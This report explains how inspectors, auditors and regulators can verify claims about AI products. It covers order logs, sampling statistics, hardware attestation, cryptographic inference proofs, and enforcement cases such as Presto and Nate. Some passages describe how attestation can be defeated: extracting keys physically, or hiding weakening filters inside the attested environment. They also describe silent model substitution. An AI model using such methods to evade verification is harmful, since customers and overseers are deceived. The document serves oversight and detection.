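Suppose a company handles 10,000 orders a day and claims that software completes 95% of them without human help. The most direct evidence is the log of each order, which should show when the customer placed it, which program or staff account did each step, and when the order went through. If the claim is true, staff accounts will appear on about 500 orders a day. The log has to include contractors, because Presto's 95% figure counted only the restaurants' own staff as human help. The inspector can also compare the log with the retailers' order confirmations. Order times are useful evidence because software takes about as long at 3 a.m. as at noon, while orders that people type in are delayed when a shift is short of workers.

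Staffing records and contractors' invoices show how much human work the company pays for. Entering 500 orders by hand at three minutes each takes 25 hours, or about three workers' shifts. If a call centre bills for 60 workers a day, the company is paying for enough time to enter 9,600 orders. The workers may have other duties, such as labelling training data, so the inspector should ask to see the tasks they received. Nate allegedly had hundreds of "purchasing assistants", so its invoices would have given an inspector immediate reason to ask whether people were entering the orders.

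A computing bill can show that a model did too little work. If running the model costs two cents per order, 9,500 automated orders a day cost $190, or about $5,700 a month. A monthly bill of $300 would cover only about one in twenty of them. A large bill is much weaker evidence that the model processed the orders, because the company may be spending the money on training. The same arithmetic applies to hosts. If one server can produce 2,000 tokens a second from the named model, a host that sells a billion tokens a day needs at least six servers. A host that rents only two is probably running a smaller model or a compressed copy.

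To check a claim that a particular model is being served, the inspector needs serving records, which list the model that answered each request. *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026) could cover only the requests of the subscriber who posted it, while an inspector with OpenAI's records could count the rerouted requests of every customer. A reseller's equivalent records are its bills from hosts. If it sold 100 million tokens as GPT-5 but bought 64 million from GPT-5 and 36 million from GPT-5-mini, it diverted 36% of that traffic.

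Supplier contracts show which technology the company did not build. In August 2023, employees of an investment bank who had studied one of Presto's filings still had to ask whether Presto's supplier was "providing the underlying AI technology". They also asked whether Presto could keep serving its largest customer if the supplier left. Reading the licence agreement would have settled the first question and probably the second. The inspector should also check that the contract lets the company examine the supplier's records, because Presto published its supplier's automation figures without verifying them.

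A dishonest company can alter its own logs, but they would still have to match the call centre's invoices, the cloud provider's bills and the retailers' confirmations, which other companies hold. The inspector can also ask the company to log out all its workers for an hour and see which orders still go through. The first version of Presto's own system would have completed no orders during that hour.

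### How many orders to check

To test the 95% claim, the inspector draws 100 past orders at random, traces each one through the records, and finds that people handled 15. If the claim were true, the average would be 5, and the chance of finding exactly *k* would be

P(*k*) = C(100, *k*) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(100, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* orders from 100. Adding these chances for every *k* from 15 to 100 gives 0.00014, or about 1 in 7,400. The inspector can safely reject the claim. The true automation rate is less certain. With 95% confidence, it lies between about 76% and 91%.

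Eight orders handled by people would not have been enough to reject the claim, because a truthful company would have eight or more about 13% of the time. If the inspector rejects the claim at ten or more, the false-alarm rate is about 3%, but the inspector would catch a company with a true automation rate of 90% only about 55% of the time. With 400 orders and a threshold of 29, the false-alarm rate is still about 3%, and the chance of catching that company rises to about 98%.

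A company might instead claim that people almost never handle an order. The earlier rule for software failures applies here. If the inspector checks 300 random orders and finds that people handled none of them, the inspector can be 95% confident that people handle less than about 1% of orders (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%), though the share may not be zero.

These checks fail if the company chooses which orders the inspector sees. A company that automates only 30% of its 10,000 daily orders still has 3,000 automated ones, and it could show the inspector 300 of those without falsifying any records. The checks also fail if the company knows the sample in advance, as Nate allegedly did with investors' test orders.

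The inspector should start with a complete list of past orders and compare its length with the payment company's records, in case any are missing. Past orders are better than new ones because the company being inspected can no longer change how it handled them. The inspector should then copy the logs before picking order numbers with a random-number generator, so that the company can't edit the chosen entries.

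### Attestation in secure hardware

Invoices and order times come partly from other companies, but a serving record that names a model usually comes only from the company under inspection. A digital signature doesn't make the record independent because, as *FlashProve-Next* (2026) points out, a signed receipt is a statement by the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect. Attestation relies instead on a statement that the hardware signs.

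It requires a trusted execution environment, which *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) defines as a processor feature that protects a computation from the rest of the system. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this works on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. With a check on the model's weights added, the process has five steps:

1. The developer, or an evaluator who has tested the model, publishes a hash of the weights and another of the software that runs them. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one weight changes it.
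2. The host starts the software in the protected environment. The processor encrypts the environment's memory with keys that the host's operating system never has. The hardware also encrypts the links to the graphics chips.
3. The processor calculates the hash of the software as it starts. The software then calculates the hash of the weights as it loads them.
4. The customer sends a random number. The hardware returns signed reports that include the hashes and this number, which shows that the reports are not old ones.
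5. The customer checks the signatures against the chip makers' public keys and compares the hashes with the published ones. If everything matches, the customer sends the request, encrypted so that only the protected environment can read it.

A hash doesn't reveal the weights, so this can work for secret models too. An evaluator could publish the hash of the model it tested, and any customer could then check whether the same model is answering. This would close the gap that Abraham and Bucknall found between published safety results and the systems companies currently serve.

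The protection has little effect on speed. Cai and colleagues ran a Llama model with 8 billion weights on one Nvidia H100 chip, with and without the protection. With 64 requests at once, the protection cut output from 971 to 943 tokens a second, or about 3%, and lengthened the wait for the first token from 68 to 79 milliseconds. With a single request, output fell by 15%, but commercial hosts usually serve many customers at once. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* reports an overhead of under 7% for a Llama model of the same size and almost none for one with 70 billion weights.

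Adoption is a bigger obstacle than cost, because the provider has to offer attestation and let someone trustworthy read the software, since the hash of an unknown program is useless to a customer. *FlashProve-Next* adds that the method ties providers to particular graphics chips and does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

Customers must also trust the chip makers' keys and firmware. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract a server's secret attestation keys, given physical access to the server. Chip makers generally don't promise protection against physical attacks, which is a serious weakness here because the host under suspicion often has physical control of the server.

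### Cryptographic proofs of a model's computation

A cryptographic proof can show which weights produced an answer without requiring the customer to trust a chip. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the weights without revealing them. It then calculates a proof that those weights produce a given output from a given input. The customer's computer checks the proof against the commitment. A provider that used different weights would have almost no chance of producing a valid proof.

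These proofs used to be far too slow for commercial use. zkLLM, a system from 2024, takes 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion weights, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). *Sable* (2026) reports a much faster system, which needs 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second per weight and token on a model with 32 billion weights. At that rate, proving 1,000 tokens takes about 15 to 24 seconds, compared with about 16 minutes at zkLLM's rate of 30.2 trillionths. Sable's faster chip accounts for part of the difference. Sable does not yet keep the weights secret, but a rival system, FlashProve, does so with a similar proving time for each weight that the model uses.

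That is still expensive. *FlashProve-Next* puts FlashProve's proving time at 71 to 93 times what an ordinary system needs to read the same text. A provider could not afford to prove every answer, but customers could demand proofs of a random few. If a provider diverts 10% of requests, the chance that 30 random requests all went to the right model is

0.9³⁰ ≈ 4%

so 30 proofs would very probably expose it. Proving one request in 1,000 would add about 7% to 9% to the cost of reading the requests. The provider must send its answers before it learns which ones the customer wants proved, for the same reason that a company must not choose the orders an inspector checks.

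An honest provider may also be unable to produce a proof, because on long texts the model it runs can give a different answer from the version being proved. Systems like FlashProve prove a version that uses whole-number arithmetic, while commercial services usually use faster arithmetic that rounds differently. *Towards Verifiable AI* proposes a lighter method that takes 6 milliseconds to commit to a run and 12 to check it, but its proofs are about 3.4 megabytes, compared with zkLLM's 183 kilobytes. The method checks values along a path through the network instead of the whole calculation, so one check presumably gives weaker assurance.

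An inspector inside the company can check with fewer resources by running the request again and comparing the answers. This requires the weights, the full input and the random seed that determined which tokens the model picked. Customers of a secret model never have all of these, but a company could give them to an inspector.

### What a proof of identity leaves out

Attestation and cryptographic proofs can show that particular weights turned one input into one output, but not that the company used the output. A shopping company could run an attested model on every order, ignore the result, and have a call-centre worker complete the purchase. The proof would be valid even though the claim of automation was false, so an inspector would also need the order logs and invoices.

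Software outside the attested environment can also change what the customer gets. It could add hidden instructions to the request, filter the answer, or send only some customers' requests to the attested environment. Customers can prevent much of this by encrypting their requests directly to that environment and accepting only answers it has signed.

A filter inside the protected environment is harder to notice, because its code is part of what the hardware measures. All three methods Anthropic listed for weakening Fable's answers could have run there with a valid attestation. Customers would have learned of this only if someone had read the software and told them.

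### Employees and whistleblowers

Employees can often see a false claim long before an inspector arrives, as several executives at Presto did. In 2026, how well the law protects American whistleblowers depends on where they work and whom they tell. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects people who report suspected fraud to a supervisor or a federal agency, but it mainly covers companies with publicly traded securities, so it would not have helped Nate's staff. The Dodd-Frank Act also covers reports about private companies, and it offers whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money collected in cases with penalties above $1 million. But in 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that Dodd-Frank's protection against retaliation applies only to people who have reported to the SEC. An SEC rule also forbids companies to use confidentiality agreements to stop people from reporting to the agency.

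Neither law generally protects people who go to the press. The Information's report exposing Nate's hidden workers relied on two people with direct knowledge of the company's practices. If they were employees, theirs was one of the least protected kinds of disclosure. Call-centre workers abroad also have little protection, because federal appeals courts have held that the laws' bans on retaliation don't cover people who work overseas.

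Newer laws protect some whistleblowers. Since January 2026, a California law has protected certain safety staff at developers of the most advanced models if they report catastrophic risks or breaches of that law. It would rarely cover a report about a hidden call centre or a cheap substitute model. The European Union's whistleblower rules are broader. They cover breaches of consumer law and, since August 2026, of the AI Act, and can protect someone who goes public after official channels have failed.

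Secrecy within a company can defeat all of these laws, because people can report only what they know. Nate's workers in the Philippines knew they were placing the orders, but they may not have known what Saniger was telling investors. Most of the office staff knew the public claims but not the automation rate, which Saniger allegedly kept from them. Only a small group knew both the automation rate and the claims, and Saniger controlled their jobs. Companies could make this kind of fraud harder by showing all employees the automation rate and the claims made to investors.

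### Auditors' access and trade secrets

Auditors often get little more access than customers do. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that even professional testers could not readily tell whether Claude Fable 5 or a lesser model was answering. On one test, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%, so a score published under Fable's name would have largely or entirely reflected another model's performance. Anthropic's serving records could have shown which model answered each question.

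To check a company's description of its product, auditors need to choose their own samples, see the records behind any summary, and interview employees without managers present. They also need the right to publish their conclusions without the company's approval. METR did not have that right when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol.

Companies may object that such access would expose trade secrets, which is a reasonable concern for some records. Order logs contain customers' addresses, supplier contracts contain prices, and details of a safety classifier could help people evade it. But auditors can read these records on the company's premises under a duty of confidentiality, as financial auditors already do with contracts and payrolls, and publish only the automation rate and how they measured it. To check that rate, they need to know who handled each order, but not what the customer bought.

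A company's automation rate is a poor trade secret. A competitor who learned that software completes 60% of a rival's orders would know something about the rival's costs, but nothing about how to build the software. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that Saniger called the rate a trade secret at Nate, where hiding it was valuable only because investors believed it was above 90%.

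## Punishing false claims after the fact

Company records can prove that a seller described its product falsely, but a false description is unlawful only if it also meets a legal test. American federal law has no specific offence of misrepresenting an AI system. Agencies and prosecutors instead use general laws against deception, most of them decades old, and which law they choose depends largely on whom the seller deceived.

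| Law | What the accuser must prove | Who it protects |
|---|---|---|
| FTC Act, Section 5 | A claim or omission likely to mislead reasonable customers about something material | Consumers and business customers |
| Securities Act, Section 17(a)(2) | A material falsehood or half-truth that brought in money from selling securities (carelessness is enough) | Investors |
| SEC Rule 10b-5 | A material falsehood or half-truth connected with a securities trade, made knowingly or recklessly | Investors, who can also sue |
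| Wire fraud | A scheme to get money or property through material lies, using electronic communications, with intent to defraud | Anyone the scheme targets |
| Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act | False, misleading or deceptive conduct in trade | Consumers, including smaller businesses |
| Contract law | The seller did not deliver what it promised | The customer |

### The tests for deception and fraud

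The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) set out its test for deception in 1983. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices about the product. The FTC does not have to prove that the seller meant to deceive. It judges the overall impression, so correcting a misleading headline in small print is not enough.

A seller must also have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, so the FTC may not have to prove the claim false. Workado marketed its tool for detecting AI-written text for all kinds of writing, although it had trained the tool almost entirely on academic work. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*, Workado may now advertise the tool's accuracy only if it has "competent and reliable evidence", which it must keep. Presto would have struggled to meet that standard,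 because it published its supplier's automation figures without checking them.

In securities law, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. An automation rate is usually material because it determines whether a growing company will have to keep hiring.

Customers can be victims of wire fraud even when the product they receive is satisfactory. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), a contractor won bridge-painting work by falsely promising to buy supplies from a disadvantaged business. The painting was fine, but the Supreme Court upheld the conviction because the contractor had used the lie to win the contract. By the same reasoning, a host that deliberately sells one model under another's name cannot defend itself by showing that the substitute answers well. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the model's identity mattered to customers and that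 the host intended to deceive them.

### Presto's settlement

Presto settled with the SEC in January 2025. The SEC found that the company had breached Section 17(a)(2), as well as Section 13(a) of the Securities Exchange Act and Rule 13a-11, which require listed companies to file accurate reports. Presto had raised money while making the false claims, including $9.5 million in a private share sale in May 2023.

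The evidence of materiality came from investment professionals. In December 2022, an asset manager told Presto that it had to be "front and center" about having only one commercial deployment of Presto Voice and no patented technology. The manager warned that anyone who discovered this after talking to the company would be very unlikely to invest.

Presto also breached Rule 13a-15(a), which requires companies to have disclosure controls, meaning procedures for ensuring their filings are accurate. It had none from September 2022 to December 2024, though it adopted a policy for reviewing press releases in December 2023. Regulators could use this rule more often, because lacking these procedures is itself unlawful and an examiner can discover that they are missing without knowing how the product works.

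The SEC ordered Presto to stop breaking these rules but did not fine it, after considering its financial condition, cooperation and improved disclosures. Nasdaq had suspended trading in Presto's shares the previous August, so the shareholders Presto had misled would have borne part of any fine.

The charge seems mild for this conduct, since Section 17(a)(2) requires only negligence. Several executives had objected to the published rates, and according to the SEC's order, Presto understood that its terminology was likely to mislead investors. Companies can often negotiate the charge when they settle, so a negligence charge is weak evidence that Presto was merely careless.

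### The case against Nate's founder

In April 2025 the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York charged Albert Saniger with one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years. The SEC (2025) brought a civil case under Section 17(a) and Rule 10b-5, seeking to make him give up his gains with interest, pay a penalty and accept a ban on serving as an officer or director. Debevoise's *The SEC and DOJ Signal Continued Focus on AI Washing* (2025) notes that the cases concern a private company's fundraising, so securities law also applies to start-ups that are not publicly traded.

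This response was much harsher than the one Presto received for similar claims, as White & Case, which represented Presto, points out in *Evolution of AI washing enforcement*. The alleged concealment probably explains much of the difference. According to the firm's summary of the indictment, Saniger had investors' test orders prioritized and told the contractors to remove any mention of Nate from their social media. Prosecutors have to prove intent beyond reasonable doubt, and hiding the workers is evidence that he knew what investors would think of them.

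Saniger's lawyers could argue, as he told investors after the 2022 news report, that people handled only unusual purchases and supporting tasks. They could also argue that "success rate" meant completed orders, whoever completed them, or that he honestly believed his engineers' technology worked. The argument about "success rate" is weak if the jury accepts that the investor had asked specifically about human involvement. Honest belief would be a defence to fraud, but prosecutors say that an internal dashboard showed the automation rate and that Saniger restricted access to it. Hoping that the technology would work later is not a defence to claiming that it already worked.

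The criminal case has moved slowly. Saniger pleaded not guilty in December 2025 and was free on a $250,000 bond that allowed him to live in Spain, according to MLex. Quinn Emanuel wrote in June 2026 that pretrial motions were due in September and the court had scheduled a status conference for November 5. A trial is therefore unlikely before 2027. The civil case was further behind because the SEC had to serve Saniger in Spain under an international treaty.

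Quinn Emanuel calls this the first case about AI disclosures to head for trial instead of a settlement. A jury recently decided a similar question about ordinary software. In August 2026 it convicted Japheth Dillman, a founder of the cryptocurrency firm Block Bits, of wire fraud and conspiracy. Dillman had falsely told investors that the firm's automatic trading platform was running, and his co-founder testified against him under a plea agreement (Law360's *Founder Of Crypto Startup Block Bits Convicted Of Fraud*). *Gaming Company Founder Convicted of Allegedly Defrauding Investors* (Faridi, 2026) reports that the investors lost nearly $1 million and that the trial took ten days. The jury could decide whether the platform was running without deciding what counts as AI, and a jury in Saniger's case may not need to decide that either.

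### The FTC's record since 2024

The FTC announced five cases in September 2024 as "Operation AI Comply". One was against DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the service could not substitute for a human lawyer, and DoNotPay settled for $193,000, according to GZERO Media's *FTC cracks down on deceptive claims with AI*. Three others were against companies that promised passive income from AI-powered online shops, and the fifth was against Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool.

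The campaign continued after the change of administration in 2025, but law firms disagree about its size. DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts the May 2026 action against Cox Media Group as the thirteenth AI-washing case the FTC had filed since 2024. Fleischaker counts more than a dozen in 2025 alone. The two counts can't both be right under the same definition, since the FTC also brought cases in 2024 and 2026. Fleischaker includes cases "associated with" AI washing, which is probably a broader category. The totals also depend on what counts as one case, since DLA Piper counts the Cox action once although the FTC filed three complaints. Neither figure shows how many companies lied about what produces their product's output.

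By DLA Piper's count, seven of the last eight cases involved claims made to other businesses. This development helps oversight, because most buyers of model access are businesses. Fleischaker advises companies that the FTC holds claims made to sophisticated business buyers to the same standards as claims made to consumers.

The FTC can also punish a company that supplies another with the means to deceive. It charged MindSift and 1010 Digital Works with giving Cox misleading marketing materials, sales pitches and answers to customers' questions about the "Active Listening" service. According to the FTC, Cox had to pay $880,000 and the other two $25,000 each. A supplier that sold a cheap model as GPT-5 and gave resellers false documentation to pass on to customers could face the same charge.

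### Claims about mechanism and claims about earnings

Many of the FTC's AI cases are mainly about money-making schemes. Air AI sold AI products and licences to small businesses, and the FTC alleged that it made false promises about earnings and refunds and misrepresented how well its services performed. Growth Cave promised that its "AI software" would do nearly all the work of setting up an online course, according to Everything-PR's *Operation AI Comply*.

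Investigators can expose a false promise of earnings by comparing it with what buyers earned, but to expose a false claim about how a product works, they need order logs, invoices or a test of the model. Air AI's product, for example, could have been exactly the kind of AI the company described and still have earned its buyers nothing. LexBlog's *FTC Announces New Enforcement Actions on Marketing of AI Enabled Products* (2024) reports that the FTC also warns against confusing the use of AI to develop a product with the sale of a product that contains AI.

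| Case | Main false claim alleged | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Presto (SEC) | Mechanism | None |
| Delphia (SEC) | Mechanism | $225,000 penalty |
| Global Predictions (SEC) | Mechanism | $175,000 penalty |
| Cox and two suppliers (FTC) | Mechanism | $930,000 for refunds |
| DoNotPay (FTC) | Performance | $193,000 |
| Air AI (FTC) | Earnings and refunds | $18 million judgment, of which it pays $50,000 |
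| Growth Cave (FTC) | Earnings and automation | $48.6 million in judgments, partly suspended |

The earnings cases produced the largest judgments, partly because the FTC has a specific rule on selling business opportunities, and companies that break such a rule can face fines and claims for refunds. A first violation of Section 5's general ban on deception carries no fine, and since a 2021 Supreme Court decision, the FTC has had no quick way to win refunds in court for deception that breaks no specific rule. It can still negotiate refunds, as it did with Cox, and a company that then breaks a final order can be fined up to $53,088 per violation.

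A large judgment may bring in very little money. Air AI's operators will pay less than 0.3% of theirs because they could not pay the full amount, according to CFO Dive.

### Why the FTC dropped the Rytr order

Rytr's subscribers could use its tool to write customer reviews, including false ones. In 2024, the FTC accused Rytr of supplying the means to deceive, and the settlement order banned the company from offering any service that generates reviews. The FTC set the order aside on December 22, 2025, by a vote of 2 to 0, concluding that the facts alleged did not amount to a violation and that the order unduly burdened innovation. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes this as the agency's first action under the White House's AI Action Plan, which calls for a review of past FTC orders.

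The decision changes little for companies that misdescribe their own products. Nobody had accused Rytr of lying about what its tool was, and the FTC promised to keep acting against companies that deceive consumers about what their AI can do. Unlike Rytr, Cox's suppliers allegedly wrote the misleading sales material themselves. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* predicts that the FTC will want evidence of consumer harm before it calls a practice unfair, but unfairness is a separate charge from deception.

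Frankfurt Kurnit's *No More Rytr's Block* reports that the FTC reopened more orders in 2025 than in any earlier year, and warns that settled precedents are becoming less reliable. A company under a long-term order may now hope that a later commission will cancel it.

### Texas and Pieces Technologies

States have their own laws against deceptive trade practices, and their attorneys general can act when federal agencies do not. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarizes patients' records for hospital staff. At least four large Texas hospitals were using the software. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000, and Paxton's office alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine.

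The claim was about performance, but the remedy is relevant here. For five years, if Pieces advertises such a figure, it must either explain what the figure means and how the company calculated it, or hire an independent auditor to check it. A similar order would have forced Presto to explain that its "non-intervention" rate ignored the off-site workers.

The figure also shows why regulators demand evidence. To be 95% confident that the rate of severe errors is below 1 in 100,000, a tester would need to check about 300,000 random summaries and find no severe errors. At two minutes per summary, this would take a doctor 10,000 hours.

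### Suits by customers, investors and competitors

A customer who paid for one model and received another has a fairly simple claim for breach of contract, with no need to prove intent. The difficulty is that the loss is often too small to justify a lawsuit. Suppose a customer spends $5,000 on GPT-5 through a reseller that diverts 36% of requests to a model worth a fifth as much. The overcharge is

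$5,000 × 0.36 × 0.8 = $1,440

Many resellers are also hard to sue, because nobody can verify who runs them.

In a civil suit, the customer only has to show that a swap is more likely than not. If two thirds of the hosts that fail a statistical test are really diverting traffic, a failed test meets that standard, though it falls far short of proof beyond reasonable doubt. The test may be more useful for getting the lawsuit started, because the customer's lawyers can then demand the host's serving records, which would settle the question.

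Investors who sue under Rule 10b-5 face more obstacles than the SEC does. They must show that they relied on the falsehood and that it caused their loss, and they must plead specific facts about the defendant's state of mind before they can see internal documents. Even so, Fleischaker reports that investors filed several AI-washing suits against public companies in 2026. Competitors can also sue under the Lanham Act, a federal law on false advertising. A shopping app that admitted using human workers could in principle have sued Nate for the customers it lost.

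### European and British consumer law

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans false or misleading claims likely to lead an average consumer to a decision they would not otherwise have made. It also bans leaving out important information. For widespread violations across several EU countries, the maximum fine national authorities can impose must be at least 4% of the company's turnover in those countries. The directive mainly protects consumers, so a business that buys access to a model depends more on contract law and narrower rules about misleading advertising.

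In 2025, Italy's competition authority used consumer law to investigate DeepSeek for failing to warn users clearly enough that its chatbot could produce false information. It closed the case after the company promised better warnings. The case concerned the reliability of the chatbot's answers rather than which system produced them.

British consumer law has a similar test. Since April 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority has been able to decide that a company has broken consumer law and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, without going to court. A fine that large could deter a big company far more than the sums in the American cases about how a system works.

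### Weaknesses of punishment after the fact

Charges usually come years after the claims. Saniger allegedly began misleading investors in spring 2019, six years before his indictment, and his company, Nate, had collapsed by the time he was charged. The gap between claims and charges was just over three years for Presto and two and a half for Air AI. A model may be in use for only a few months, so a case about model substitution would probably end long after customers had stopped using the model.

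The amounts are also small compared with the possible gains. If a false claim is worth *G* to a company and the chance of punishment is *p*, a fine *F* removes the expected profit only when

*p* × *F* > *G*

If the chance of punishment were one in ten, Delphia's $225,000 penalty would cancel out a gain of only $22,500. This calculation leaves out legal fees, lost reputation and the risk of prison, which may worry founders more than any fine. The former chief executive of the advertising company Kubient went to prison for fraud. But enforcement has become less likely overall. According to Paul Weiss' *SEC Enforcement 2025 Year in Review*, the SEC brought 313 new actions in the 2025 financial year, the fewest in a decade and 27% below the year before.

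The most serious cases protect investors. The charges against Saniger describe investors as the victims, although strangers had typed thousands of shoppers' payment details into retailers' websites. An independent safety evaluator who wastes months testing the wrong model may be neither an investor nor a customer, and so may have no claim. A member of the public whom the untested model harms indirectly may also have no claim, unless another law covers the injury.

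Vague claims often escape liability because courts treat general praise such as "next-generation" or "revolutionary" as "puffery", meaning sales talk on which no reasonable buyer relies. A claimed automation rate of 95%, however, is specific enough to be false. A company that publishes its rate therefore takes a legal risk that a competitor with an "AI-powered" slogan avoids. This discourages companies from publishing figures, which is a problem if regulators want more of them.

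Practices that a company has technically disclosed are harder to judge. The FTC rejected the claim by Cox and its suppliers that people had "opted in" to having their conversations recorded by accepting apps' terms of service. The SEC found that one mention of a partnership did not disclose Presto's reliance on its supplier. These decisions suggest that Anthropic could not have relied entirely on its long system card to disclose Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguard. But the card was public and accurate, so a deception case would have been far from certain.

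### Is existing law enough?

Quinn Emanuel argues that the SEC is applying familiar theories to a new kind of company, and older cases support this. Theranos told investors that its own device could run many tests on a few drops of blood, but it processed most samples on modified commercial machines. The truck maker Nikola released a video in which a prototype seemed to drive along a road but was rolling downhill. Nikola agreed to pay a $125 million penalty. Neither case required a law specific to the technology, because general prohibitions on lying still apply when technology changes.

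Supporters of this view also worry that honest start-ups would have to pay lawyers and auditors to comply with a new rule, while a founder willing to deceive investors might lie on a form too. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, told the Senate in April 2026 that the agency encourages growth in AI by "targeting bad actors". On this view, punishing liars lets honest companies benefit from customers' trust without adding to their paperwork.

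The argument is right about most of the known false statements, which were probably unlawful when the companies made them. It is weaker on detection, because a ban on lying deters little when nobody outside the company can check the claim. Journalists exposed Theranos and Nate, and an investment firm betting against Nikola's shares exposed the truck video.

Existing law is also much weaker against silence than against false statements. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors cannot sue under Rule 10b-5(b) over an omission unless it makes something the company did say misleading. The FTC's test gives customers somewhat more protection, but it is still much harder to accuse a company that says nothing about how its product works than one that publishes a false rate.

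## Disclosure rules that would prevent misrepresentation

A disclosure rule requires a company to describe how its product works before anyone complains, whereas a ban on deception lets it say nothing. The European Union and California already have disclosure rules for some AI companies, and New York will from January 2027, but these rules are mainly meant for safety. Few of them would have made Nate or Presto reveal who was placing the orders.

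### What the EU requires

The AI Act's most detailed disclosure rules cover "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) must write technical documentation for regulators. The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires this documentation to identify the system's version, its relation to earlier versions, and any pre-trained systems from other companies, including how the provider modified them. The documentation must also include test reports that the people responsible have dated and signed. If the documentation is honest, an inspector could use it to answer most questions about what produces the output.

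Deployers, the businesses that use the system, get instructions instead. According to the European Commission's *Article 13*, these must cover the accuracy the system reached in testing, the measures for human oversight, and how to collect the system's logs. The instructions don't have to name a base model. Human oversight here means that people monitor the system and can overrule it, so a provider could describe it without disclosing how much of the work people do.

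Neither duty applies yet. An amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 13*). The European Parliament and Council of the EU explained in the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) that late technical standards had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

A simpler duty has applied since August 2, 2026. According to the European Commission, providers must make sure people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system. *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems* quotes an exception for cases where this is obvious. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard puts the maximum fine for most companies at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Providers must also put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, and older systems had until December 2,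 2026 to comply, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). The marks show that software made the content, but they don't identify the model.

This duty requires a company to tell customers that its chatbot is not a person, but it doesn't require the company to disclose that people are doing work it attributes to AI. The Act also applies only to systems that infer how to generate their outputs, according to the definition in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A company that passed off a call centre as software could therefore defend itself against a charge under the Act by admitting that it had no AI system to document, though it would still have to answer for the deception under consumer law.

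Makers of general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, have had separate duties since August 2, 2025. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires them to keep technical documentation for regulators who request it, inform companies that build on the model, and publish a summary of the training content. Because these duties fall on the model's maker, and the Act defines a distributor as a company that supplies an AI system, a reseller that only forwards requests to another company's model seems to have no duty under the Act to name that model.

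### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a report with each new model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. Catastrophic risk includes the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. Each violation can cost up to $1 million.

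New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Amendments have brought it close to California's law, with a similar ban on false statements. It allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Both laws prohibit a false description of a model only if it concerns catastrophic risk. A developer could break them by publishing reassuring results from an early checkpoint as if they described the released model, but not by publishing a false automation rate or an inflated coding score. Nate and Presto were also far too small for either law to cover them.

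| Duty | Who gets the information | In force | What it reveals about the mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU technical documentation | Regulators | December 2027 or August 2028 | Versions, outside models, signed tests |
| EU instructions for deployers | Business users | December 2027 or August 2028 | Oversight measures and logs |
| EU notice of AI | Users | August 2026 | Only that the system is AI |
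| EU duties on general-purpose models | Regulators, companies building on the model, the public | August 2025, with fines since August 2026 | How the maker trained the model |
| California SB 53 | The public | January 2026 | Little beyond safety tests |
| New York RAISE Act | The public | January 2027 | Little beyond safety tests |

### Was Cursor the provider of Composer 2?

Cursor's launch post for Composer 2 left out the base model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The EU's rules may have required Cursor to name it, depending on whether Cursor had changed Kimi enough to become the provider of a new model.

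Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) treat a company that modifies a general-purpose model as its provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the company's own training must use more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Cursor said the base model accounted for about a quarter of the computing, eWeek reported, so Cursor's own training used about three times as much as the original, or about nine times the threshold. Cursor would exceed the threshold even if its figure were somewhat off, because a company crosses it once its own training exceeds a quarter of the total. For the successor, Composer 2.5, Cursor's *Composer* attributes 85% of the computing to additional training, which is about 5.7 times the computing used for the original.

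Composer 2 probably counts as a general-purpose model, though Cursor could argue otherwise because it describes the model as specialized entirely in coding. The European Commission's *General FAQ* presumes that a model is general-purpose if it generates language and its training took more than 10²³ operations, with exceptions only for models that lack significant generality. Composer 2 is far above that figure, and people also use it to answer questions and monitor long-running jobs. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, though, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

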